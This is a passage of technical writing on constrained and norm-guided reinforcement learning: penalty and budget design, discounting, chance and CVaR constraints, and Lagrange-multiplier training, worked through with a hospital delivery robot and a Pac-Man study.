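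These tests show that the encoding can express the three kinds of norm, but they are small and deterministic. In the pacifist test, the designers also forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, which ruled out circling at home. They set the penalties by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues calculated the smallest penalties that work for the same pair of norms and got 2.9 and 67.7. The larger penalty is for the secondary duty because the merchant loses more by handing over the goods than by taking a detour, so the sizes don't indicate which norm matters more.

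*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extends the method to neural networks and applies it to a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, and the highest possible score is 1,795. One norm prohibits eating ghosts. A second, an achievement obligation, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, so the two conflict. A third, a contrary-to-duty norm, requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

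They trained agents with two standard algorithms: deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. They set the penalties by automatic search. The networks received 83 features of the game and the state of each automaton. The table gives per-game averages for 20 separately trained policies, each tested on 10,000 games.

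| Norms in training | Algorithm | No ghost eaten by 100 points | Ghosts eaten | Missed stops | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 3.43 | 84% | 1,490 |
| none | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% | 1,498 |
| eat no ghosts | DQN | | 0.009 | | 93% | 869 |
| eat no ghosts | PPO | | 0.005 | | 89% | 839 |
| eat no ghosts; eat one by 100 points | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | | 18% | 44 |
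| eat no ghosts; eat one by 100 points | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | | 82% | 909 |
| both, and stop after eating | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0 | 77% | 856 |
| both, and stop after eating | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

With the single prohibition, violations fell by more than 99%, but the PPO agents still ate a ghost about once in 200 games.

The contrary-to-duty norm worked well. Without norms, PPO agents failed to stop after about 93% of the ghosts they ate, compared with about 0.3% under all three norms. The number of ghosts eaten per game rose only from 1.03 to 1.10, so having a way to make amends did not noticeably encourage the agents to eat more. The comparison is rough, because the search chose new penalties for each set of norms.

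With the two conflicting norms, the DQN agents missed the ghost deadline in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining half, they did neither, which is possible only if the score never reached 100. An agent that loses early complies with both norms, because the deadline never arrives. It is unclear whether the agents learned to lose early or just played badly, but a designer who looked only at violations would overrate them.

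An agent that is too cautious to use a permission violates no norm, so counting violations does not detect this failure. When a permission allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, DQN agents used it 1.90 times per game, but PPO agents used it only 0.73 times and scored 963 instead of 1,214. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

DQN could also learn the simpler norms from raw images, but training from images failed with the conflicting norms, including the set with the contrary-to-duty obligation. They attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and the penalty for it. Even in the image experiments, the network received the correct automaton states, so it did not have to work out whether a norm applied.

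### One budget per norm

All of these experiments subtract fixed penalties from the reward. If each norm had its own budget instead, the designer would not have to work out penalties such as 2.9 and 67.7, but would have to choose the budgets just as carefully.

The budget for a contrary-to-duty norm is easy to get wrong because it limits missed calls per episode, not per wet entry. A robot cannot miss more calls than it makes wet entries, so if both budgets are 0.1, the budget on missed calls has no effect and the robot never has to call. To require a call after at least 90% of wet entries, the designer can use the combined cost c₂ − 0.1c₁ with a budget of 0, where c₁ counts wet entries and c₂ counts missed calls. The separate budget on c₁ has to stay, because under the combined cost alone each wet entry would let the robot miss another 0.1 calls.

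A budget is also fixed in advance, while the number of unavoidable violations depends on the circumstances. For the pacifist merchant, without discounting, a budget of 1 for dangerous areas and 0 for refusing to hand over goods gives the right behaviour on the original map. On a map with two unavoidable dangerous areas, no policy that reaches the market meets the budget. On a map with none, the budget allows the merchant one unnecessary visit. Fixed penalties adapt better because each visit incurs a penalty, so the merchant makes only the visits whose benefit outweighs it.

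Exceptions can also fail when norms have separate budgets. The credit for a permission has to go into the same cost as the prohibition it lifts. Otherwise it doesn't offset the penalty, and permitted behaviour uses up the prohibition's budget.

### Deriving obligations from utility

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) derives obligations from the reward, whereas the methods so far start from a norm and attach a cost to its violation. In its logic, an agent ought to bring something about if every policy that maximises its expected reward does so. The algorithm finds an optimal policy, removes the actions that policy does not take and checks whether the remaining behaviour satisfies a formula such as "avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75". For a model with 50,000 states, this took about 25 seconds.

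Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. The policy with the highest reward almost always flies over a playground, so by the definition above, the drone has no obligation to avoid it. The designers have to impose the obligation from outside, and a second algorithm adjusts the policy until it complies. In their best experiment, the drone avoided the playground with probability about 0.75, and its expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120.

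The approach naturally defines the duties after a violation as whatever the optimal policy does from then on. In one test, the drone ought to fly to a checkpoint, and if the wind blows it off course, it ought to return to the start and try again. This definition is useful for checking what a reward function implies, but less useful for stating what a hospital wants. After a wet entry, calling the cleaner only lowers the delivery robot's reward, so the robot would have no duty to call.

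Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, respond by assuming a second, implicit reward under which the imposed obligation would be optimal. They acknowledge that this is circular. To say which behaviour the second reward should favour, the designer needs a logical statement of the norm, and that statement seems to make the reward unnecessary.

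Both papers contrast their constraints with those of constrained MDPs, which limit an expected cost instead of a probability. The two are equivalent for a simple safety rule whose violation incurs a single undiscounted cost of 1, as on the delivery robot's routes, where requiring compliance with probability at least 0.9 is the same as setting a budget of 0.1. The class of policies matters more. Makarova and Abbas consider only those that always take the same action in the same state. Under the ward rule alone, with compliance required in 90% of episodes, such a policy must take the long route and earns 6, while a robot that picks its route by a coin toss meets the requirement and earns 8.

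## Choosing what the cost counts and how large the budget is

A budget of 0.1 amounts to a compliance probability of 0.9 on the delivery robot's routes. The same budget can be much stricter or looser with a different monitor or with discounting.

### Probability, count or time

In the section on monitors, the trace with two violations had a total cost of 1, 2 or 5, depending on the monitor. The average cost over episodes therefore measures something different for each monitor.

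| Monitor | Expected total cost, undiscounted | A budget of 0.1 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing, cost on entry | probability that an episode contains a violation | a violation in 10% of episodes |
| Resetting | number of violations per episode | one violation per ten episodes |
| Absorbing, cost at every step | number of steps from the first violation to the end | one such step per ten episodes |

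With a resetting monitor, the expected number of violations in an episode is only an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If N is the number of violations in an episode, Markov's inequality gives P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], because N is at least 1 in every episode with a violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same bound by summing the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step.

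A budget of 0.1 on the count therefore guarantees that at most 10% of episodes contain a violation, but it excludes some policies that meet this limit. Suppose a robot that enters the ward with wet wheels always does so five times in the same episode. The short route then has an expected cost of 1 instead of 0.2, so the robot may take it in only 10% of episodes instead of 50%. Its expected reward falls from 8 to 6.4.

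*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assigns a cost of 1 to every state that violates the rule, which gives the agent a more detailed learning signal than a single verdict. As in the other designs, the total is zero exactly when no state violates the rule, but otherwise it depends on how many states do. An absorbing monitor counts every state from the first violation onward, so a violation at step 3 of a 100-step episode has a total cost of 98, and one at the last step has a total cost of 1. A budget of 0.1 allows the early violation in about one episode in a thousand and the late one in one episode in ten, so the agent gains by delaying the violation.

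Time is the right measure for some rules, such as a limit on exposure to a hazard. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses Safety-Gymnasium benchmark tasks in which an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each step in violation adds to the cost, and the budget is 25.

### What discounting does to a budget

With a discount factor γ, a violation at step t adds γᵗ to the total cost instead of 1. If the robot can break the rule only at step t, a budget d allows it to do so with probability up to d/γᵗ. The table uses γ = 0.99 and d = 0.05.

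| Step of the violation | Discounted cost | Probability the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.083 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.37 |
| 299 | 0.0495 | 1 |

From step 299 on, the robot can break the rule in every episode and stay within the budget.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, interpret discounting as a random end to the episode. If the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, it reaches step t with probability γᵗ, and its expected undiscounted cost equals the discounted cost of an endless episode. With γ = 0.99, the episode lasts 100 steps on average. This interpretation suits a machine that could break down at any moment better than it suits a delivery, which ends when the robot reaches the ward door.

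On an endless trace, discounting also makes the totals from the two absorbing monitors differ only by a constant factor. A violation at step t adds γᵗ if the monitor emits a cost only on entry, and γᵗ/(1 − γ) if it emits one at every step from then on. The factor is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes this identity to the probability that accumulated cost reaches any given level by the random end.

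Discounting can also favor delay. Suppose the reward is undiscounted, waiting is free, and the robot incurs any cost as soon as it sets off. If it always waits 138 steps and then takes the short route, its expected discounted cost falls from 0.2 to 0.05. It then satisfies a budget of 0.05 and earns the full reward of 10, but still breaks the rule in one episode out of five. If the reward has the same discount as the cost, waiting shrinks both and no longer helps.

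The budget and the measured cost must also be on the same scale, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion for violations that are spread evenly over an episode of N steps. If the tolerated fraction of steps in violation is ρ, the discounted budget is

d = ρ(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows an average cost of 0.025 per step, which converts to a discounted budget of 2.5 at γ = 0.99. A designer who instead limits the discounted cost to 25 allows the agent to spend a quarter of its time in violation, ten times as much as intended.

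This kind of mismatch also affects training. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that most benchmarks limit the undiscounted cost of finite episodes, while deep learning algorithms predict the next policy's cost with a formula for infinite, discounted ones. In a simple test, the error in the predicted change in cost was larger than the change itself. Their method instead differentiates the total cost over whole episodes, which requires a differentiable simulator or learned model.

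### Two agents with the same average

Agent A breaks the rule once in 5% of its episodes. Agent B breaks it 50 times in 0.1% of its episodes. Neither breaks it in its other episodes. With a resetting monitor and no discounting, both have an expected cost of 0.05, so a budget on expected cost allows both or neither.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of any violation | 0.05 | 0.001 |
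| Probability of more than 10 violations | 0 | 0.001 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 5 |
| Expected cost in excess of 1 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Highest cost of any episode | 1 | 50 |

A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost C exceeds a threshold η. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives it as P(C > η) ≤ ε. With η = 0 and ε = 0.01, agent B passes and agent A fails. With η = 10 and ε = 0.0005, agent A passes and agent B fails. The designer therefore has to decide whether frequent small failures or rare large ones are worse.

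Chance constraints matter most when compliance is judged separately for each episode. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents, for which a limit on expected cost does not capture whether each request complies.

Chance constraints are harder to train with than limits on expected cost, because tail probabilities don't add up from step to step as expected costs do. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) explains that the usual step-by-step recursion works only if the state includes the cost so far. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) includes the remaining budget in the state, and rounds the initial budget down and each cost up so that rounding can only overstate the risk.

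When every cost is 0 or 1, a finite automaton can keep this record exactly. To limit the probability of more than 10 violations, the designer makes the monitor count to 11 and emit a single cost of 1 on the eleventh violation. The expected cost then equals that probability, so an ordinary constrained MDP can enforce the limit. The absorbing monitor with a cost on entry is the simplest case, where the count stops at one.

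Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The policy's mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at level 0.1 is 100.

CVaR distinguishes agent A from agent B only when α is below 0.05. At α = 0.1, it is 0.5 for both, because the worst tenth of episodes contains all of either agent's violations. Since costs are never negative, CVaR can never exceed the mean cost divided by α. A budget of 2.5 on the mean cost therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1, but it excludes some policies that spread their cost more evenly and would also meet this CVaR limit.

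Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. This is weaker evidence against limits on average cost than it seems, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average. The exception was constrained policy optimization on one task, which met the budget with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. However, it had barely learned the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

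Stronger constraints did not help on that task. None of the 17 configurations, including one without any constraint, brought the worst tenth within the budget, and the return collapsed as the constraints tightened. But on two simulated running tasks, several methods, including ordinary training with a lower budget, succeeded without losing return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

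Their tests used 100 episodes per policy, which is too few to reliably catch an agent like B. Such an agent would complete all 100 without a violation about 90% of the time.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the expected excess over the budget rather than the average cost, so an episode below the budget cannot compensate for one above it. In a simulated driving task, their agent with an average-cost constraint kept its mean cost just under the budget, but individual episodes often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than double the budget. With the excess constraint, the expected excess was almost zero and the return fell only a little.

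### Limits on every step or every episode

Wachi and colleagues collect seven common constraints, which the table restates in the notation used here.

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d |
| State | the same, with cₜ = 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere |
| Joint chance | P(any unsafe state in the episode) ≤ d |
| Expected instantaneous | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ at every step t |
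| Almost-sure cumulative | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 |
| Almost-sure instantaneous, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 at every step t |
| Almost-sure instantaneous, varying limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 at every step t |

The survey leaves temporal logic rules outside this scheme. Adding a monitor lets the scheme cover them, because the violation states are then a set of unsafe states in the product of the system and the monitor.

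A state-wise constraint applies at each step separately, so limiting the expected cost at each step can still allow unsafe states in many episodes. If each of 100 independent steps has a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, 63% of episodes contain at least one unsafe step. Paternain and colleagues therefore define safety by the probability of staying safe throughout the episode.

An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability one. Neither agent A nor agent B satisfies an almost-sure budget below 1, and agent B needs a budget of 50. The size of the budget still matters, because a robot that enters the ward with wet wheels exactly once in *every* episode meets an almost-sure budget of 1, even though its expected cost is 20 times that of agent A. Only a budget of zero means "never", since any positive threshold explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes.

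Wachi and colleagues show how to turn an almost-sure cumulative constraint into a state-wise one. The remaining budget starts at η₀ = d and follows

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ)/γ

The episode stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget ηₜ. To know this limit, the agent needs ηₜ in its state alongside the monitor's state. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea after training. It sets a threshold for each action based on the remaining budget and time, and replaces actions that exceed it.

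"Worst-case" has at least two meanings. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) use it for the worst point in an episode. They train a small language model to reason like a larger one and require that, almost surely, the average cost over every prefix of the output is at most d. With d = 0.1, a limit on the average over a full 100-step output allows a single error with a cost of 10 if the other steps cost nothing. The prefix constraint limits the cost of an error at the fifth step to 0.5, and later steps cannot make up for a larger one.

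*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the worst plausible model of the environment. It still limits expected cost, but the limit must hold for every model that fits the data. Suppose the hospital knows only that the short route's violation probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The robot must plan for 0.3, so with a budget of 0.1 it can take the short route in a third of its episodes, for an expected reward of about 7.3. This protects against a wrong estimate but does not address the difference between agents A and B.

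### A discounted budget that guarantees a probability

A designer may want to limit the probability of a violation but train with discounted costs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to choose the cost. Let an episode have steps 0 to T, and let δ be the tolerated probability that it contains an unsafe step. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected discounted total must be at most zero. This is the same as a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a budget of

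d = δ(1 + γ + … + γᵀ)/(T + 1)

Without discounting, d = δ, and the bound on the number of violations gives the guarantee directly, as Paternain and colleagues had already proved. With discounting, a violation might come at the last step, where it costs only γᵀ, so the probability can be as high as d/γᵀ. The guarantee becomes

P(violation) ≤ δ + δ(κ − 1), where κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ⁻ᵀ)/(T + 1)

The second term is the error. It is at most δT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ) and vanishes as γ approaches 1, but it grows quickly with the length of the episode. For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99:

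| T | Budget d | Error term | Guaranteed limit | Budget that guarantees 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.0067 |
| 500 | 0.0099 | 1.46 | none | 0.00033 |

The last column uses a correction that amounts to d = δγᵀ, which Mestres and colleagues also give. Paternain and colleagues had derived the same budget for tasks without a fixed end, where it guarantees safety up to step T. Meeting this budget is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so the budget excludes some safe policies. With T = 200, it excludes a policy that breaks the rule at the first step in 1% of episodes, although that is only a fifth of the allowed rate.

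For the ward rule, an absorbing monitor with an undiscounted cost on entry avoids the error term, but it gives the agent very little feedback. Mestres and colleagues found that constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly for this reason. They instead trained with a discounted cost that rises as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region. They tested this on a humanoid robot walking, squatting and crawling, with simulated episodes of 500 steps. The resulting policies broke the safety limits far less often than policies from ordinary training. The paper describes its guarantees as loose compared to the safety achieved.

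### From violations per day to a budget

A hospital is more likely to know how many violations per day it can tolerate than how many per episode. Suppose it has 20 robots that each make 30 deliveries a day, and it can tolerate an average of three wet entries a day. There are 600 episodes a day, so

d = 3/600 = 0.005

With this budget, the robot can take the short route in 2.5% of episodes and earn an expected reward of 6.1. For any budget d up to 0.2, its best expected reward is 6 + 20d, so the hospital can see how much reward a larger budget adds. For harder tasks, nobody knows the curve of reward against budget in advance. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's policy takes the budget as an input, so a designer can measure the curve after a single training run.

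The budget limits only the average number of violations per day. If violations are independent, the daily number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and with a mean of three, about one day in twelve has six or more. To have at most three violations on 95% of days, the hospital needs a mean of about 1.37 a day, or d = 0.0023. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a burst pipe would put spills in front of many robots on the same day. If the fleet doubles, the budget per episode has to halve to keep the same daily average.

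Discounting can invalidate this calculation. Suppose a delivery takes 1,200 steps and the training algorithm uses γ = 0.99. The conversion in *Feasible Actor-Critic* gives a discounted budget of about 0.0004, but it assumes that violations are spread evenly over the episode. Wet entries happen at the ward door, near the end, where the discounted cost of a violation is about 0.000006. A robot that broke the rule on every delivery would be far within the budget. The hospital should use undiscounted costs, or a discount factor close enough to 1 that the last step still counts. With γ = 0.9999, a violation at step 1,200 has a discounted cost of 0.89, and a budget of 0.005 × 0.89, about 0.0044, guarantees the intended rate.

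Small budgets also require accurate sensors. The spill detector's false alarms gave the long route a measured cost of 0.39, 78 times the budget of 0.005. No policy could meet the budget until the hospital improved the detector.

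## Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Once the hospital has a monitor and a budget, it needs an algorithm that finds a good policy within that budget. The most common approach charges the agent for cost at an adjustable rate, the multiplier λ ≥ 0. The combined objective is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, λd is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

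### The training loop

Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a clean version of the usual loop, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, run a similar loop with automata as monitors. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with the monitor alongside. At every step it chooses an action from the product state (s, u), and the algorithm records the reward and the monitor's cost.
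2. The algorithm averages the total cost per episode over the batch, which gives an estimate Ĵ_c of the expected cost.
3. It improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost. With PPO, this means replacing the usual advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, with A_r − λA_c. Separate networks estimate the future reward and the future cost.
4. It updates the multiplier, with step size β:

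λ ← max(0, λ + β(Ĵ_c − d))

λ rises when the agent is over budget, which increases the penalty for violations, and falls when the agent is under budget, which lets it pursue more reward. λ cannot go below zero, because a negative value would reward violations. Designers often set an upper limit as well.

### The delivery robot with a budget of 0.05

Suppose the hospital sets d = 0.05. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, its expected reward is 6 + 4q and its expected cost is 0.2q. The best policy within the budget has q = 0.25 and an expected reward of 7.

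A fixed penalty cannot produce this policy. With a penalty of λ per violation, the short route is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the long route is worth 6, so the two are equal at

λ = (10 − 6)/0.2 = 20

With a penalty of 19, the short route is worth 6.2 and the robot always takes it, incurring four times the budgeted cost. With a penalty of 21, the short route is worth 5.8, so the robot always takes the long route and earns 1 less than it could within the budget. At exactly 20, every value of q is equally good, so the objective does not favour 0.25.

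Now suppose the multiplier λ adjusts after each round, starting at 0 with a step size of 22, and that the cost estimates are exact and the robot always finds the best route for the current λ. A round on the short route raises λ by 22 × 0.15 = 3.3, and a round on the long route lowers it by 22 × 0.05 = 1.1. After six updates λ is 19.8, and from then on it cycles through four values.

| λ | Best route | Expected cost | Change in λ |
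|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8 | short | 0.2 | +3.3 |
| 23.1 | long | 0 | −1.1 |
| 22.0 | long | 0 | −1.1 |
| 20.9 | long | 0 | −1.1 |

The robot takes the short route in one round out of four, so over a full cycle its average cost is 0.05 and its average reward is 7. These averages are exactly right, but the policy in every individual round is wrong. If the hospital stops training after a short-route round, it gets a robot that breaks the rule four times as often as the budget allows.

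A smaller step size doesn't help much. With a step size of 2.2, λ stays between 19.91 and 20.24, but the robot still switches routes in the same pattern. λ also takes 60 updates instead of six to reach 19.8, and the robot takes the short route in all of those rounds.

The cycle occurs only if the agent can both exceed and undershoot the budget. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains why constraints at the extreme end of the range rarely cause oscillation. With a budget of zero, the excess cost is never negative, so λ never falls. For the delivery robot, λ would rise past 20 and stay there, and the robot would keep taking the long route.

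### Average policies and final policies

The average works out for a simple reason. Each update raises λ by at least β(J_c − d), because stopping at zero can only add to it. If λ starts at 0 and is λ_T after T rounds, then

average cost over T rounds − d ≤ λ_T/(βT)

As long as λ stays bounded, any excess in the average cost shrinks towards zero. In the example, λ is 22 after 100 rounds, so the average cost is 0.06. After 1,000 rounds, the average cost is 0.051.

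In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study a method that updates the policy only once per round. They prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation over T rounds both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, whatever the number of states. Reaching an average error of 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 10,000 rounds.

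To benefit from such a guarantee, the hospital would have to deploy a mixture policy, which means storing the policy from every round and picking one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that any one of the stored policies may violate the constraint badly. In practice, people deploy the policy from the last round, called the last iterate, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the standard method's final policy violated its constraint because of oscillation.

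### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use control theory to explain the oscillation. The standard update adds up the past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over budget, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the budget, and by then it is too high. The multiplier therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

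One remedy adds two terms to the multiplier. The first is proportional to the current excess cost, so the penalty responds at once. The second depends on how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty starts to rise before the cost reaches its limit. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, the standard multiplier oscillated throughout training, while the new one damped the swings and kept the cost within the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and cancels outside disturbances. The standard update and the one with the added terms are both special cases of this method, but all tests so far have been in simulation.

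These controllers rely on a policy that changes gradually. They could not make the delivery robot in the example settle, because every λ other than 20 has a single best route, and the robot switches to it completely. To fix this, the designer has to change the policy's objective.

The usual change is an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting randomly. Suppose the robot receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its choice, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Its best probability of taking the short route is then

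q = 1/(1 + e^(−(4 − 0.2λ)/τ))

which falls smoothly as λ rises. With τ = 1 and the same step size of 22, λ rises steadily to about 25.5 and stays there, and the robot takes the short route in a quarter of its episodes. In longer tasks, the bonus also encourages randomness at steps where it only loses reward. The regularised method in the 2023 experiment met its constraint at the end but earned slightly less than the best method. That was an "optimistic" method, which uses the latest gradient to anticipate the next one, and it showed almost no oscillation.

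Another option is to penalise large multipliers. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the budget, even with perfect cost estimates. A quadratic penalty on λ makes this response continuous. However, with a plain penalty of (μ/2)λ², the multiplier becomes (J_c − d)/μ, which is positive only while the agent is over budget. With μ = 0.001, a multiplier of 20 requires the cost to stay 0.02 above the budget. The designer can compensate by training with a lower budget.

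Lu and colleagues combine an entropy bonus with a penalty on λ and prove that the final policy converges. Their method needs only one policy update per round. Given a good starting policy, the number of updates that guarantees an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. They list an earlier guarantee under similarly weak assumptions that grows as 1/ε^10, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. The proofs cover policies stored as tables and a class of log-linear policies, but not deep networks.

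### When the best multiplier gives the right answer

For any λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. This value is at least as high as the best reward within the budget, because for a policy that meets the budget, the term −λ(J_c − d) is zero or positive. For the delivery robot,

D(λ) = max(10 − 0.15λ, 6 + 0.05λ)

The minimum is 7, at λ = 20, and the best policy within the budget also has a reward of 7. In general, the difference between these two values is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained MDPs, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition).

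The agent must also be allowed to use any randomized policy. If the delivery robot had to take the same route every time, its best reward within the budget would be 6, but the minimum of D would still be 7.

The proof shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. A policy's occupation measure is the (discounted) share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of some other policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the originals. Applying this to the best policies for two budgets shows that the curve of reward against budget lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. For the delivery robot, the curve up to d = 0.2 is the line 6 + 20d from the previous section. Its slope is the critical multiplier, so the multiplier is also the reward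 lost per unit of reduction in the budget.

Ding and colleagues give an upper bound on the best multiplier. If a policy's cost is ξ below the budget, the best multiplier is at most the difference between the optimal reward and that policy's reward, divided by ξ. For the long route, this is (7 − 6)/0.05 = 20, which equals the best multiplier. If the hospital knew only that the optimal reward was at most 10, the bound would be 80, which is still a useful upper limit for λ during training.

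The theorem guarantees only that the best multiplier gives the right value. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues read more into it, concluding that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than the ordinary kind, except for finding the multipliers. But at λ = 20, always taking the short route has the same Lagrangian value as the best policy, and its cost is four times the budget. This is consistent with an example from the same researchers in which no fixed weighting produces the required behaviour.

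Neural networks add an error because they can only approximate the ideal policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network's action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most ε in every state, the occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per state could lead to a difference of 0.1 in the occupation measures.

### An exact solution when the model is known

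If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the state space is small, there is no need for a multiplier loop. Altman's linear program finds the best policy directly. Its unknowns are x(s, u, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in product state (s, u):

maximise Σ x(s, u, a) r(s, u, a)

subject to Σ x(s, u, a) c(s, u, a) ≤ d

and, for every product state (s′, u′),

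Σₐ x(s′, u′, a) = μ(s′, u′) + γ Σ x(s, u, a) p(s′, u′ | s, u, a)

where r and c are the expected reward and cost of the action, μ is the probability of starting in a product state, and every x is at least zero. The last line requires the agent to enter each state as often as it acts there. The best policy takes action a with probability x(s, u, a) divided by the total for that product state.

The delivery robot has one decision, with two unknowns, x_short and x_long. The program maximises 10x_short + 6x_long subject to x_short + x_long = 1 and 0.2x_short ≤ 0.05. A solver finds the solution, x_short = 0.25 and x_long = 0.75, without oscillating. It also reports the Lagrange multiplier for the cost constraint, which is 20 here.

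A map with 10,000 states, a three-state monitor and five actions has 150,000 unknowns, which is manageable. If the state is a camera image, there are too many states to list. Ding and colleagues prefer to search over policies directly because this handles large state spaces and needs only simulated episodes.

### Fixed penalties and learned multipliers in experiments

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a fixed penalty transfers poorly between tasks. The researchers tested eight penalty values from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The agent kept at least 75% of its unpenalised return with penalties up to 1 in a dark-room navigation task, up to 10 in two other tasks and up to 30 in the remaining two.

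Wang and colleagues compared a learned multiplier with a fixed penalty on underwater vehicles, with a budget on average thruster power in watts. Across three vehicles and four tasks, the learned multiplier gave the lowest power in all 12 settings, 14% to 65% below an agent trained only on the task. The fixed penalty sometimes backfired. The table shows results for a hybrid air and underwater vehicle that has to hover in place.

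| Training | Average power | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,908 W | 71% |
| Fixed energy weight | 2,029 W | 18% |
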